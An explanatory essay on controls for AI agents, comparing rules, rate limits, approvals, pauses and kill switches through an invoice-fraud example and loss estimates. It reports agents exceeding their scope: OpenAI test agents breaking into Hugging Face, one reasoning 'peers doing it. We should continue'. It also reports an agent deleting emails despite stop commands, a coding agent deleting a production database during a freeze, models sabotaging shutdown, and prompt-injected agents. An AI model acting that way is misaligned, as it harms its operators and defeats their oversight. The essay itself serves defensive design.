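A company uses rules, rate limits and approvals to decide whether an agent may take a particular action, and a kill switch to decide whether the agent may act at all.

| Control | What it acts on | When it acts | What it must know | Who decides | Cost if wrongly used | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement | One action | Before the action runs | Whether the action breaks a written rule | The people who wrote the rule, in advance | One genuine payment fails | The agent carries on with its other work |
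| Rate limit | The pace | Before an action runs, once the agent has used up its allowance | How many actions the agent has taken recently | The people who set the cap, in advance | Genuine payments go out late | Automatically, as the allowance refills |
| Approval workflow | One action | Before the action runs | Whether this action is right in this case | A reviewer, case by case | One genuine payment waits or fails | When the reviewer answers |
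| Kill switch | The whole agent | After the agent has begun to misbehave | Whether anyone can still trust the agent to act | An authorised person, during the incident | All the agent's work stops, some of it half finished | A person clears the agent and restarts it |

A rate limit also involves a decision about an action. The software determines whether a payment may run now or has come too soon after the others, without examining what the payment is for.

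### A judgement about the agent

Suppose a manager logs in and finds that the invoice agent has made 60 payments in ten minutes, most of them to an account she has never seen. Some may be genuine. Checking each one against the company's orders would take her two hours at two minutes per payment, and at the same pace the agent would make another 720 payments in that time. She can use a kill switch before checking any of them, because she only has to conclude that she can no longer trust the agent to act, and a look at the list is enough for that.

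*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to continuing harm. Nobody has to identify the harmful step first. The stop also covers actions that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, because it applies to whatever the agent might do next.

A formula from Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, helps to make the difference exact. They describe a policy as a function of four things:

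*probability of a violation = f(agent, steps so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)*

An ordinary permission, such as "this agent may send email", doesn't depend on the steps the agent has already taken. Once somebody presses a kill switch, it blocks every action the agent proposes, whether that is a $990 payment, a $5 payment or a search for a supplier's phone number.

Kaptein and colleagues include the steps taken so far because many violations result from a sequence of steps. In one of their examples, an agent on a bank's advisory side reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they can breach the barrier between the two sides.

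The table says that policy enforcement acts on one action because a rule can depend on many steps and still block only the next one. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes rules that depend on who is calling, the time, a score for suspected attacks, or earlier events in the session. In each case the software answers a single request, and the agent is free to make another.

Approval works the same way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) makes it the last of three checks on every action, after rules that block dangerous actions and rules that allow low-risk ones. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that a policy can call for.

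Whether we judge the agent or its action also affects which response makes sense. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish news report, the security company Check Point distinguishes hijacked agents from over-eager ones. If an outsider has taken control of an agent, for instance by feeding it malicious instructions, Check Point recommends stopping it immediately. The company considers over-eager agents much more common. These agents meet an obstacle and delete files or use a tool they should not in order to finish their task. For them, Check Point recommends blocking the dangerous action and suggesting a safe alternative. In laboratory tests by Check Point, which sells security products, the suggestions prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did with no protection.

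The advice fits the main distinction. Correcting one action may be enough for an over-eager agent, because it is still working for the company. The invoice agent is working for a fraudster, so any action it takes next is suspect. But both kinds of agent can make the same forbidden request, and a manager may have to decide how to respond before she knows which kind she has.

The person operating the kill switch may not know which agent to stop. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes this objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*: "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." If three agents share one bank login, the bank's records will show the fraudulent payments but not which agent made them. A kill switch lets its user avoid judging each action, but only if someone can connect the harm to an agent.

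### A gate before the act and a checkpoint after it

A company can have a person review an agent's work before an action runs or after the agent has done a certain amount of work. This choice became a point of dispute over the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which Nada Madkour and five co-authors wrote for UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The profile extends a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

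Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a commentary on the profile, objects that the profile's controls assume away the problem they are meant to solve. The profile recommends checkpoints for human oversight, which take effect when an agent has worked unsupervised for a set time, made a set number of calls or requested something outside its scope. The commentary argues that by then the agent has already made the decisions that matter. It favours a gate that requires a person to authorise specified high-risk actions before they run.

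With a checkpoint after every 50 calls, the invoice agent could make 50 payments of $990 and lose $49,500 before anyone looked. A gate before the first payment to a new account would prevent that loss.

But the commentary criticizes the profile too harshly. PPC Land reports that the profile also calls for human review of high-risk or anomalous actions, approval of any communication with outsiders, and checks on an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, all of which are gates. Each tool call is also a separate request where a company could insert a checkpoint, although the commentary claims that agents do not work in discrete steps that would allow this. The commentary's own gate depends on tool calls being separate requests.

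A checkpoint also has an advantage over a gate, which holds only the actions that somebody thought to list. The company's $1,000 gate held none of the fraudulent payments. A reviewer at a checkpoint sees the whole run, including the payments that no gate held, and can ask whether the agent itself has gone wrong. If it has, the reviewer needs a kill switch to stop it.

The profile recommends shutdown responses of different severity, which PPC Land lists as partial or complete shutdown, limits on particular capabilities, and manual shutdown as a last resort. The organisation must then investigate the cause and decide what to fix before it reactivates the agent. In the table's terms, a limit on one capability is policy enforcement and a complete shutdown is a kill switch.

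Stanford Law School faults the profile for treating shutdown as the end of a single program. An agent may already have passed tasks and credentials to other agents, and "Killing the parent does not recall the children." "The whole agent" in the table therefore has to include any agents it has started.

The commentary is less convincing when it criticizes the profile for not explaining how a shutdown mechanism would survive an agent that works around it. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown 79 times out of 100, but the commentary doesn't explain how to prevent this either. It describes its own kill switch only as an immediate stop that saves the agent's state and keeps an unalterable log. The commentary also promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls without giving test results for them. The catalogue does, however, list the kill switch, quarantine, approval gate,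 and limiter on speed and spending separately.

### Borderline cases

Some controls combine features from different rows of the table. Two questions help to classify them:

- Does the control block everything the agent can do, whatever the action?
- Does the block hold until a person decides that the agent may act again?

The second question comes from the industrial emergency stop, which stays engaged until someone deliberately resets it. A control is a kill switch only if the answer to both questions is yes.

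Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* suggests a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then confirms that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything.

#### A rule that denies everything

AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule titled "Emergency shutdown" that forbids every caller from taking any action on any resource. It overrides every rule that grants permission. This is a kill switch, although it looks like policy enforcement and runs on the same software. The rule contains no condition about the action, so nobody has to judge whether a particular action should be allowed.

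However, the rule's scope is wrong in two ways. It blocks every agent that uses the same gateway (the software through which agents reach their tools), so the company would stop its customer service agent along with its invoice agent. A narrower version that names a single caller would avoid this. The rule also covers only requests that AWS can intercept at the gateway, so it would not be a kill switch for an agent that could keep making payments through another route to the bank.

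#### Withdrawal of one tool

AWS offers another rule that disables a refund tool and leaves the other tools working. This is policy enforcement because the rule reflects a judgement about refunds, not about the agent. However, AWS's *Policy integration* labels a rule of this kind "Emergency shutdown".

Withdrawing a tool makes sense when the tool is at fault, for example if a bug makes it pay every invoice twice. It is a poor response to a deceived agent, because the agent can still do harm with its other tools. Without its payment tool, the invoice agent could still replace a genuine supplier's bank details with the fraudster's, and a clerk might later pay the wrong account by hand. Withdrawing a tool is equivalent to a kill switch only if the agent has no other tool.

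#### A spending cap that halts the agent

If the software refuses any payment above the cap but lets the agent do other work, the cap is policy enforcement. If it halts the agent altogether, it is a circuit breaker. **Whether it is also a kill switch depends on how it resets.**

Suppose the company halts the agent when it tries to send more than $5,000 to one account in a day, and the halt ends automatically at midnight. The agent makes five payments of $990, and the sixth attempt triggers the halt. The next day it makes five more. If nobody investigates, the fraudster collects $4,950 a day, or $148,500 in 30 days. The same cap would act as a kill switch if the agent stayed off until a manager had looked at the payments.

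#### A circuit breaker that trips without a human

**A circuit breaker can trigger a kill switch, which is the separate control that stops the agent.** Industry already combines the two. Feldgoise and colleagues count among emergency shutdown systems the automatic equipment that halts a refinery or chemical plant when it detects hazardous conditions.

People still make the judgement about trust, but they make it when the company sets a threshold and decides not to trust any agent that crosses it. Deciding in advance saves time during an incident, but the breaker cannot distinguish fraud from an unusually busy day at the end of the month. A breaker that cuts off only one faulty part of an agent is not a kill switch, because the rest of the agent continues to act.

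#### An approver who rejects every request

Rejecting every request is still an approval workflow, even if the approver has lost all trust in the agent. The rejections affect only the requests that reach the approver, and the $990 payments never did. If every action needed approval, rejecting them all would block the whole agent, but only while a person kept doing it, and one careless click would let an action through.

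In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a rejection can terminate the execution, but the next email could still start the invoice agent on a new run. An approver who is rejecting everything has already decided that the agent should be stopped, and should use a kill switch.

### The pause as a third option

A temporary pause blocks all of an agent's activity, so it passes the first question. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives a reason to treat it separately by presenting intervention as a third option between shutting a system down completely and letting it run as it is.

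Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in a truck. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off. They occasionally forget to switch it on again, which raises the risk of a crash. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it is active. After an emergency stop, by contrast, the operator has to restart the system, which may be slow and awkward. People therefore avoid using the emergency stop and let a faulty process continue, or they find unofficial workarounds.

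Stopping and resuming is the simplest of six levels of intervention, which Herrmann ranks by the mental effort they require. The first three would suit the invoice agent:

1. **Stop and resume.** A clerk pauses the agent while she phones a supplier.
2. **Take over or correct the work.** She pays the urgent invoices herself during the pause.
3. **Change data, limits or rules for a time.** She lowers the approval threshold from $1,000 to $100 until the end of the day.

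The higher levels involve experiments, changes that affect future cases, and changes that affect several connected processes. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan and carry out actions, and did not test them on users. Most of his examples are machines or systems for single decisions, such as a warehouse system that reorders goods. He defines every intervention as temporary, and the automated system takes over again after a set time or event.

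A pause that ends by itself is risky if the agent has received a forged instruction, because the instruction remains in the agent's conversation and the agent may carry on paying the fraudster when the pause ends. **A pause is therefore a kill switch only if it stops the entire agent until a person ends it.** This is a gentle kill switch, because the agent's unfinished work stays in place. A pause that ends by itself suits problems outside the agent, such as a bank's computer being down for an hour, when nobody doubts the agent itself.

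A manager who is unsure whether the payments are genuine can begin with that second kind. If they are, she lets the agent continue and has lost little; otherwise, she leaves it off.

**Quarantine** covers several measures, and whether it counts as a kill switch depends on how much of the agent it isolates. TechTarget's version suspends one troublesome thread or queue of transactions, so it is not a kill switch, because the agent's other work continues. In Stanford Law School's version, quarantine follows a stop and isolates the agent while the organisation reverses the agent's changes.

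MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes an "Agent Kill Switch" policy that is closer to a kill switch. After another policy flags suspicious behaviour and a person reviews it, this policy blocks the agent's access to its language model. Without a model, the agent cannot choose its next tool call. An administrator can restore access in seconds, but a kill switch may be reversible as long as a person makes the decision.

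The product works only on model connections where the customer has installed the policy. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a USA TODAY report, cites the law professor Thinh Nguyen's point that the software around a model can switch to another company's model if it loses the first. MuleSoft's quarantine is therefore a kill switch for the invoice agent only if it covers every model the agent can reach.

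### Products and laws that use the name

The USA TODAY report calls "kill switch" a catch-all phrase for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by an agent, including manual approval of the agent's access. That definition is too broad to help a company choose controls, because an approval step can't stop an agent whose harmful actions need no approval.

Lawmakers and standards bodies also group shutdown with less drastic measures. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk catastrophic damage. The bill's title refers to a kill switch, but throttling is only a rate limit. Perez notes that NIST's framework asks organisations for ways to "supersede, disengage or deactivate" AI systems. A person can supersede an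 agent's decision by replacing it and let the agent keep working.

Several commercial products do match the definition, at least as their makers describe them:

- **CrowdStrike.** An authorised administrator can end a running agent, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network, as DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* reports. For now the product stops the agent at a gateway. CrowdStrike plans to add termination on the device where the agent runs.
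- **JetStream Security.** The product revokes one agent's access rights and leaves other agents running, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). This fits, because a kill switch has to stop the whole of an agent but not every agent in the company.
- **PointGuard AI.** PointGuard AI's *Implement Agent Kill Switches* offers operators a way to stop individual agents or groups "regardless of what the agent is attempting to do". That phrase captures the main difference from the other controls.

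The login management company Okta uses the term "kill switch" for a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot obtain new access tokens (temporary digital passes to other systems), but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. These three steps are therefore not a kill switch by themselves. If the invoice agent held a bank token with an hour left on it, it could keep paying the fraudster for that hour.

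## The case for keeping the kill switch as the last resort

Security guides for AI agents tend to put the kill switch last. *The Agentic Readiness Ten*, a checklist from the vendor Check Point, begins with an inventory of agents and their access, then covers permissions and human approval, and ends with the ability to pause or disconnect an agent. OpenAI's advice to companies follows a similar order: limit an agent's access, enforce the limits before harm occurs, and provide ways to review or stop risky activity.

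The argument for this order has four premises:

1. Every preventive control sometimes fails.
2. After a failure, the agent goes on acting.
3. A stop works without a diagnosis.
4. A stop also destroys useful work and can do harm itself.

The first three premises are reasons to have a kill switch. The fourth is a reason to rely on narrower controls first, because refusing one bad payment disrupts less than halting all payments. Some of the premises are stronger than others.

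### Preventive controls sometimes fail

Good evidence supports the first premise. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a policy checker whose rules are written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. It proves that the checker decides each tool call exactly as the formal meaning of the rules requires. In one test, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. In a separate test, the checker cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. A proof that software applies its rules correctly can't show that the rules cover every harmful act.

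Stricter checking can make an agent less useful. In *AIRGuard* (2026), a guard that checks tool calls as the agent runs lowered the share of successful attacks from 22% to 4%, but a measure of useful work also fell, from 86% to 75%. A company could probably tighten its controls further, but at some point the agent would no longer be worth running.

Controls also fail when nobody is attacking, because, in Check Point's words, "permissions can be valid while the action is still wrong." PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that pays a vendor twice. The agent uses a real login, so security software registers an authorised user doing an authorised task.

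An agent's rules may conflict. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Ariel Assaraf of the monitoring company Coralogix imagines one rule that forbids access to personal data and another that tells the agent to answer only the user who asked. The agent may need personal data to obey the second rule, so it may break one rule to satisfy the other unless the company has ranked them. This problem affects rules that the agent interprets itself. Software that enforced both rules would block the agent, which is safer but leaves the user without an answer.

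### The agent goes on acting

An invoice agent deceived by a forged instruction doesn't stop after one fraudulent payment, because the instruction is still in its conversation. Blocking the payment may not stop it either. David Cottingham of the security company Airlock Digital says in Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) that blocked agents "evaluate alternatives and continue working toward their objective". His company sells a product that redirects blocked agents, but others have seen similar behaviour.

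In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, quotes a message in which one agent acknowledged that the break-in was outside its intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Few companies automatically block agents that exceed their assigned work. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, cited by PYMNTS, 11% had automatic blocking, 38% relied on a person's approval, and 24% only kept a record.

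A kill switch comes too late when an agent does all the harm in a single act. If a coding agent deletes the only copy of a database, the loss is complete before anyone can respond. Stopping the agent would prevent further actions but would not restore the database, so only a control that acts beforehand can help. A kill switch is most useful when harm builds up over many actions, as with a long series of $990 payments.

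### A stop without a diagnosis

In *Why Your AI Agent Needs a Kill Switch That Actually Works*, the developer Prakash retells an incident involving Meta's director of AI alignment. She gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her inbox and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Instead, it deleted more than 200 emails. She typed commands telling it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to her computer and force-quit every process.

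She didn't need to know why the agent had ignored her, because ending the processes worked whatever the cause. The investigation could wait until the agent was off. Prakash, whose account is second-hand, says the inbox was so large that the software compressed older messages to save space, and her instruction was among them.

Before using a kill switch, somebody has to notice that something is wrong and, as Parnes objects in Cybernews, identify the right agent. The stop command also has to reach the agent. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), very capable AI systems run across many computers, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. This problem matters less for an invoice agent that runs on software its owner controls.

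The company also needs to diagnose the problem before it restarts the agent. If it clears the alarm without finding the forged invoice, the agent may read the same invoice again and resume the payments. Stopping the agent lets the company postpone the diagnosis, which is useful when the agent is making a payment every few seconds.

### What a stop costs

Stopping an agent can leave work unfinished, such as a software migration, a customer's service request or a report, according to ETN. The damage can spread to other work that depends on the agent. In ITPro, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows built on a model could fail overnight if the model suddenly becomes unavailable. His warning concerns the shutdown of a whole model, which could affect many companies at once, so it applies only partly to a kill switch for one agent.

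The harm to the invoice company depends on when it stops the agent. A stop at two in the morning does almost no harm, because suppliers don't expect payment before the office opens. On the last afternoon of the month, it could lead to late fees. If the stop comes after the agent has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, a clerk who takes over might pay the invoice again.

ISO's standard on emergency stops addresses similar dangers. It does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It normally requires each stop button to halt the whole machine, but allows a button to cover a smaller area if stopping all linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Some equipment may have to stay on. A magnetic chuck, for instance, holds a metal part in place during cutting, and the part could come loose if the magnet lost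 power. A company that stops its invoice agent should likewise keep its payment records and fraud alerts running, because staff will need them to find out where the money went.

So the fourth premise is true, but it matters less when a stop does little harm, because there is less reason to hold it back.

### The precedent in machinery

Under ISO's standard, the emergency stop is a complementary protective measure, which "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures" or for other safety functions. A guard over a saw blade protects a worker even when she isn't paying attention, but an emergency stop protects her only if somebody sees the danger and presses the button in time.

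TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a manual button for unplanned faults that get past the automatic responses, and says that companies do not use it on its own. Stanford Law School's commentary on the Berkeley profile discusses limits on an agent's speed, spending and reach, which act before the agent's mistakes grow serious enough to require a kill switch.

The case for narrower controls is stronger than the comparison with machinery suggests. ISO tells designers to consider whether people can recognise a hazardous situation, and gives visibility, noise and odour as examples. A worker may hear a saw bind or smell a motor burning. A fraudulent $990 payment looks like any other payment, so a manager is less likely than a machine operator to notice the problem in time.

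### Layers of protection

Chemical plants face a similar design problem, and their engineers often approach it with a method called layer of protection analysis. They list the safeguards between a hazardous event and an accident, estimate how often each one fails when the plant needs it, and multiply:

*harmful events per year = hazardous events per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Here *p₁* is the probability that the first layer fails, *p₂* the probability that the second fails, and so on. Under this method, a safeguard counts as a separate layer only if it is independent, meaning that neither the original fault nor the failure of another layer would disable it.

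Suppose the invoice agent faces 1,000 hazardous events a year, such as forged invoices and misread amounts. The company has four layers of control: payment rules, a spending cap, human approval and a kill switch. Each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the company can expect 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 harmful events a year, or one every ten years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all four layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each layer still fails in 100 of the 1,000 events, but in 10 of those events all four fail together and nothing stops the agent. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than 0.1 a year. The total is about 10 harmful events a year, a hundred times as many as before.

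The same arithmetic shows how much the kill switch contributes.

| Protection | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls, no kill switch | 1 |
| Three independent controls and an independent kill switch | 0.1 |
| Three controls with a shared cause of failure, no kill switch | About 10.7 |
| The same three controls and a kill switch with the same shared cause | About 10.1 |
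| The same three controls and an independent kill switch | About 1.1 |

Of two kill switches that fail equally often, one that is independent of the other controls prevents more than nine harmful events a year, while one that shares their weakness prevents less than one.

These numbers are invented, so the comparison between the rows matters more than any single figure. One failure in ten may be too low for a kill switch that a person has to press, because the switch counts as working only if it takes effect before the loss is serious, and there may be nobody watching at night.

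### How safeguards come to fail together

A kill switch can fail along with the controls it backs up if they share a process, credentials or monitoring. If it runs in the same program as the payment rules, one crash disables both. If one administrator password works for both the rules and the switch, anyone who steals it can change the rules and turn off the switch, and so can an agent that finds it in a file. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether agents that have escaped their limits could also turn off a kill switch, which would be easy for an agent with a shared password.

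Shared monitoring is harder to spot. The rules and the manager's dashboard may both rely on the payment software's log. If the agent finds a way to pay that bypasses this software, the rules have nothing to check and the manager sees nothing unusual. Nobody then has a reason to press the kill switch, even if it works. The bank's own records would give her a separate view of the payments.

In the OpenClaw incident, the approval instruction and the typed stop commands both depended on how the model responded to messages, and both failed. Ending the processes did not depend on the model's response.

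Safeguards that rely on AI models may share weaknesses even when different companies built the models. NIST reports that in a competition to attack AI models, some families of attack often worked across several models, possibly because the models follow instructions in similarly flawed ways. Attacks that succeeded on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. If a company uses a cheap, weaker model to monitor a stronger agent, an attack that deceives the agent may well deceive the monitor too.

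Agents can also influence one another. Laurmaa, a research engineer at Check Point, put an agent on a simulated finance team. The agent needed a file from a folder it had been told not to open, and before each step it read scripted messages from ten teammates. It broke the rule less often when teammates argued for breaking it, but it tended to follow teammates who changed their own minds. It opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate switched sides and in 98% when eight did. Across more than 400 violations, it never mentioned a teammate as a reason.

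The researchers tuned the task so that the agent began close to undecided, so these figures don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. They do suggest that several agents reading the same messages are a poor substitute for separate safeguards. The agent also didn't mention its teammates, so a manager who reads the logs may miss the common cause.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven independent layers around the agents the company uses in its own security experiments, each designed on the assumption that others may fail. That is the right principle, but the number of layers matters less than whether they are separate. The invoice company would be better protected by two layers that share nothing than by seven that all depend on one password.

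### Last in design, first in an emergency

The term "last resort" describes how much a company should rely on the kill switch when designing its controls, but staff don't have to try everything else first during an incident. Once a manager knows that a fraudster is directing the agent, it would be a mistake to lower the payment threshold and wait to see whether that helps.

Check Point's distinction between hijacked and overzealous agents supports keeping the kill switch as the last resort. According to ETN, the company wants hijacked agents stopped immediately and automatically, because a person can't react at machine speed. For an overzealous agent, software compares each planned action with the agent's assigned task and redirects the agent if the two don't fit. Check Point calls this agentic steering, and its own laboratory tests favoured it.

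Research from outside the company also favours steering:

- Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, tracked how data moved through an agent's work and gave the agent specific advice when it broke a rule. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence at all.
- In *LEANGUARD*, an agent whose call was refused received either a bare denial or an explanation of the rule it had broken. The explanation led to fewer repeated attempts, and four of the five models completed more tasks.
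- *ToolSafe* (2026) gave agents feedback before they acted instead of ending the task. Harmful tool calls fell, and performance on legitimate tasks held steady or improved by about 10%.

These results complicate Check Point's distinction. *ToolSafe* found that feedback also brought agents back to their task after a prompt injection, so agents that were hijacked by Check Point's definition didn't have to be stopped.

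However, steering helps only when the software detects the bad action. It may be better to choose between steering and stopping the agent based on whether the controls detected the attack. If the payment rules block the first fraudulent instalment, the software can tell the agent to ignore the instruction and move on to the next invoice. If a manager discovers the fraud after 60 payments have gone through, she has little reason to trust the controls with the next one and should stop the agent.

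*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, cautions that blocking individual unsafe actions does not by itself ensure that the whole task ends safely.

### Kill switches and careless access

Some critics think that a kill switch encourages companies to give agents too much power. *AI kill switch misses the point*, an opinion article in TechInformed, takes the strongest position, saying that a company that relies on a kill switch has "already made a fundamental mistake". It argues that a properly governed agent never receives a task outside its policy, so there is nothing to shut down.

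That conclusion follows only if governance never fails, and the tests of preventive controls suggest that it sometimes does. The invoice agent's task was legitimate, but an invoice it had to read for that task caused the problem.

NHI Management Group's *When does a kill switch create more risk than it removes?* argues that a kill switch becomes a problem when it is the main protection around an agent that already has broad access. A manager who knows she can switch the agent off may approve permissions she would otherwise have questioned. The group instead recommends credentials that cover a single task and expire when it ends, with separate permissions for reading, writing and delegating work. It also suggests testing whether disabling the agent immediately ends its access. If it doesn't, the group says, the company is already using its kill switch to make up for weak limits on access.

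Narrow access makes the kill switch less necessary and more effective. The invoice agent's credential, for example, could allow payments only to accounts on file and expire once the day's invoices are finished. The agent then couldn't pay the fraudster's new account, and a manager who pressed the kill switch would have less to shut off.

Refusing to use agents at all is not a safe alternative. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) warns that when security staff say no, employees connect agents without telling them, and those agents generally have no off switch. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the risk is plausible because a clerk can start processing invoices with a free online agent without asking anyone.

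Some evidence suggests that organisations are complacent about the switch itself. ITPro reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. Some of those organisations may have a switch that nobody has tried, and an untested switch can give false confidence. On machinery, the contacts in an ordinary relay may weld together after many operations, so that the machine keeps running when somebody presses the emergency stop. Manufacturers developed safety relays to deal with this, using duplicate contacts and checks for such faults.

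### A costly stop may come too late

The fourth premise can undermine the third. If a stop destroys a day's work, the person at the switch will investigate to be sure before pressing it, and the money may be gone by the time she finds the cause. Telling staff that the switch is a last resort could lengthen the delay, because they may take it as an order to wait.

The best reply is to make stopping an agent less disruptive. The company can follow ISO's example and divide its systems into areas, so that stopping the invoice agent doesn't also stop the agent that answers customers. It can decide in advance who will pay urgent invoices by hand. A manager who only suspects a problem can start by pausing the agent. She also needs to know that nobody will blame her for a false alarm.

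Less disruptive stops bring a different risk, because people may use them too readily. According to ETN, Check Point warns that users may look for ways around security systems that interrupt work too easily. If a false alarm stops a finance team's agent every Friday, the team may ask for the alarm to be turned off, and the company would then be slower to notice real fraud.

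## The gap between machine speed and human reaction

The harm that a kill switch fails to prevent depends on how fast the agent works and how long people take to stop it. The reaction-time gap is the time from the start of an agent's misbehaviour until a human intervention takes effect. For the invoice agent, the gap begins with the first $990 payment to the fraudster and ends when no more payments can leave the company.

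### The four parts of the gap

Detection lasts until someone who can respond learns of the problem. If fraud starts at 2 a.m. and the first clerk logs in at 8 a.m., detection takes six hours, however good the kill switch is.

The decision stage lasts until somebody decides to stop the agent. A manager may want to check a few payments first, or may be unsure whether she is allowed to act. This stage can be long even when the danger is obvious and the button is within reach. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button, although pressing it took no permission or expertise. He died ten days later.

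Activation is the time between deciding to stop the agent and issuing a command that works. The manager may have to find a laptop, log in and pick the right agent from a list. In the OpenClaw incident, the owner's typed commands had no effect, so she had to run to her computer.

Propagation is the time the kill command needs to take effect everywhere the agent can act. It may be a fraction of a second on one server and much longer if the agent holds credentials for other systems.

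### An estimate of the loss

The limit that a token bucket puts on an agent's calls, applied to the whole reaction-time gap, gives the most harm the agent can do before it stops:

*harmful actions before the halt = burst + rate × total delay + uncounted actions in flight*

An in-flight action is one the agent has sent to another system but that hasn't finished when somebody orders the stop. Most of these actions have passed the rate limit, so the first two terms include them. The last term covers the rest. For example, if the agent sends the bank a file of 200 payments in one call, the rate limit counts one action, and the company has to add the other 199 to the last term.

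Suppose each call makes one payment and the company needs five minutes to stop the agent. With the burst of 40 calls and the rate of 20 calls a second, the agent can make 40 + 20 × 300 = 6,040 payments and lose the company $5,979,600. The table gives an invented but plausible breakdown of the five minutes.

| Part of the gap | Time | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial burst | None | 40 | $39,600 |
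| Detection | 180 seconds | 3,600 | $3,564,000 |
| Decision | 90 seconds | 1,800 | $1,782,000 |
| Activation | 20 seconds | 400 | $396,000 |
| Propagation | 10 seconds | 200 | $198,000 |
| Total | 300 seconds | 6,040 | $5,979,600 |

The company would prevent 300 payments by halving the time for activation and propagation, and 1,800 by halving the time for detection. The instant stop a vendor promises would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

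An automatic response that takes two seconds in total would allow 80 payments (a burst of 40, plus 20 per second for two seconds), or $79,200. Half of that loss comes from the burst, so a smaller burst would help more than a faster response. With a burst of five, the same response would allow 45 payments.

These are worst cases. If the agent instead makes six payments a minute, the pace the manager found when she logged in, a five-minute response costs 30 payments, or $29,700. At that pace from two until eight in the morning, the agent makes 2,160 payments and loses $2,138,400. The overnight loss is more than 70 times as large, and nearly all of the difference comes from the time taken to detect the problem.

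### Where the estimate misleads

The estimate counts actions as if each did the same harm. That is roughly true of a series of $990 payments, but many other tasks are different. If the first action does harm *h₁*, the second *h₂* and so on, a stop after N actions leaves a loss of:

*loss = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, where n = N*

When *h₁* is the whole loss and nobody can reverse it, stopping the agent after two seconds prevents no more loss than stopping it after two hours.

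*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses a publicised 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live production database even though its users had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The data was restored from a snapshot of the platform. The vendor then separated development data from production data, improved its means of undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures are meant to prevent or undo damage rather than to stop an agent faster.

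The number of actions can also overstate the harm. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation said that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This partly explains why the company's losses were limited, and it didn't depend on how quickly anyone responded.

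### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face incident shows each part of the gap. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission |
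| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff link it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
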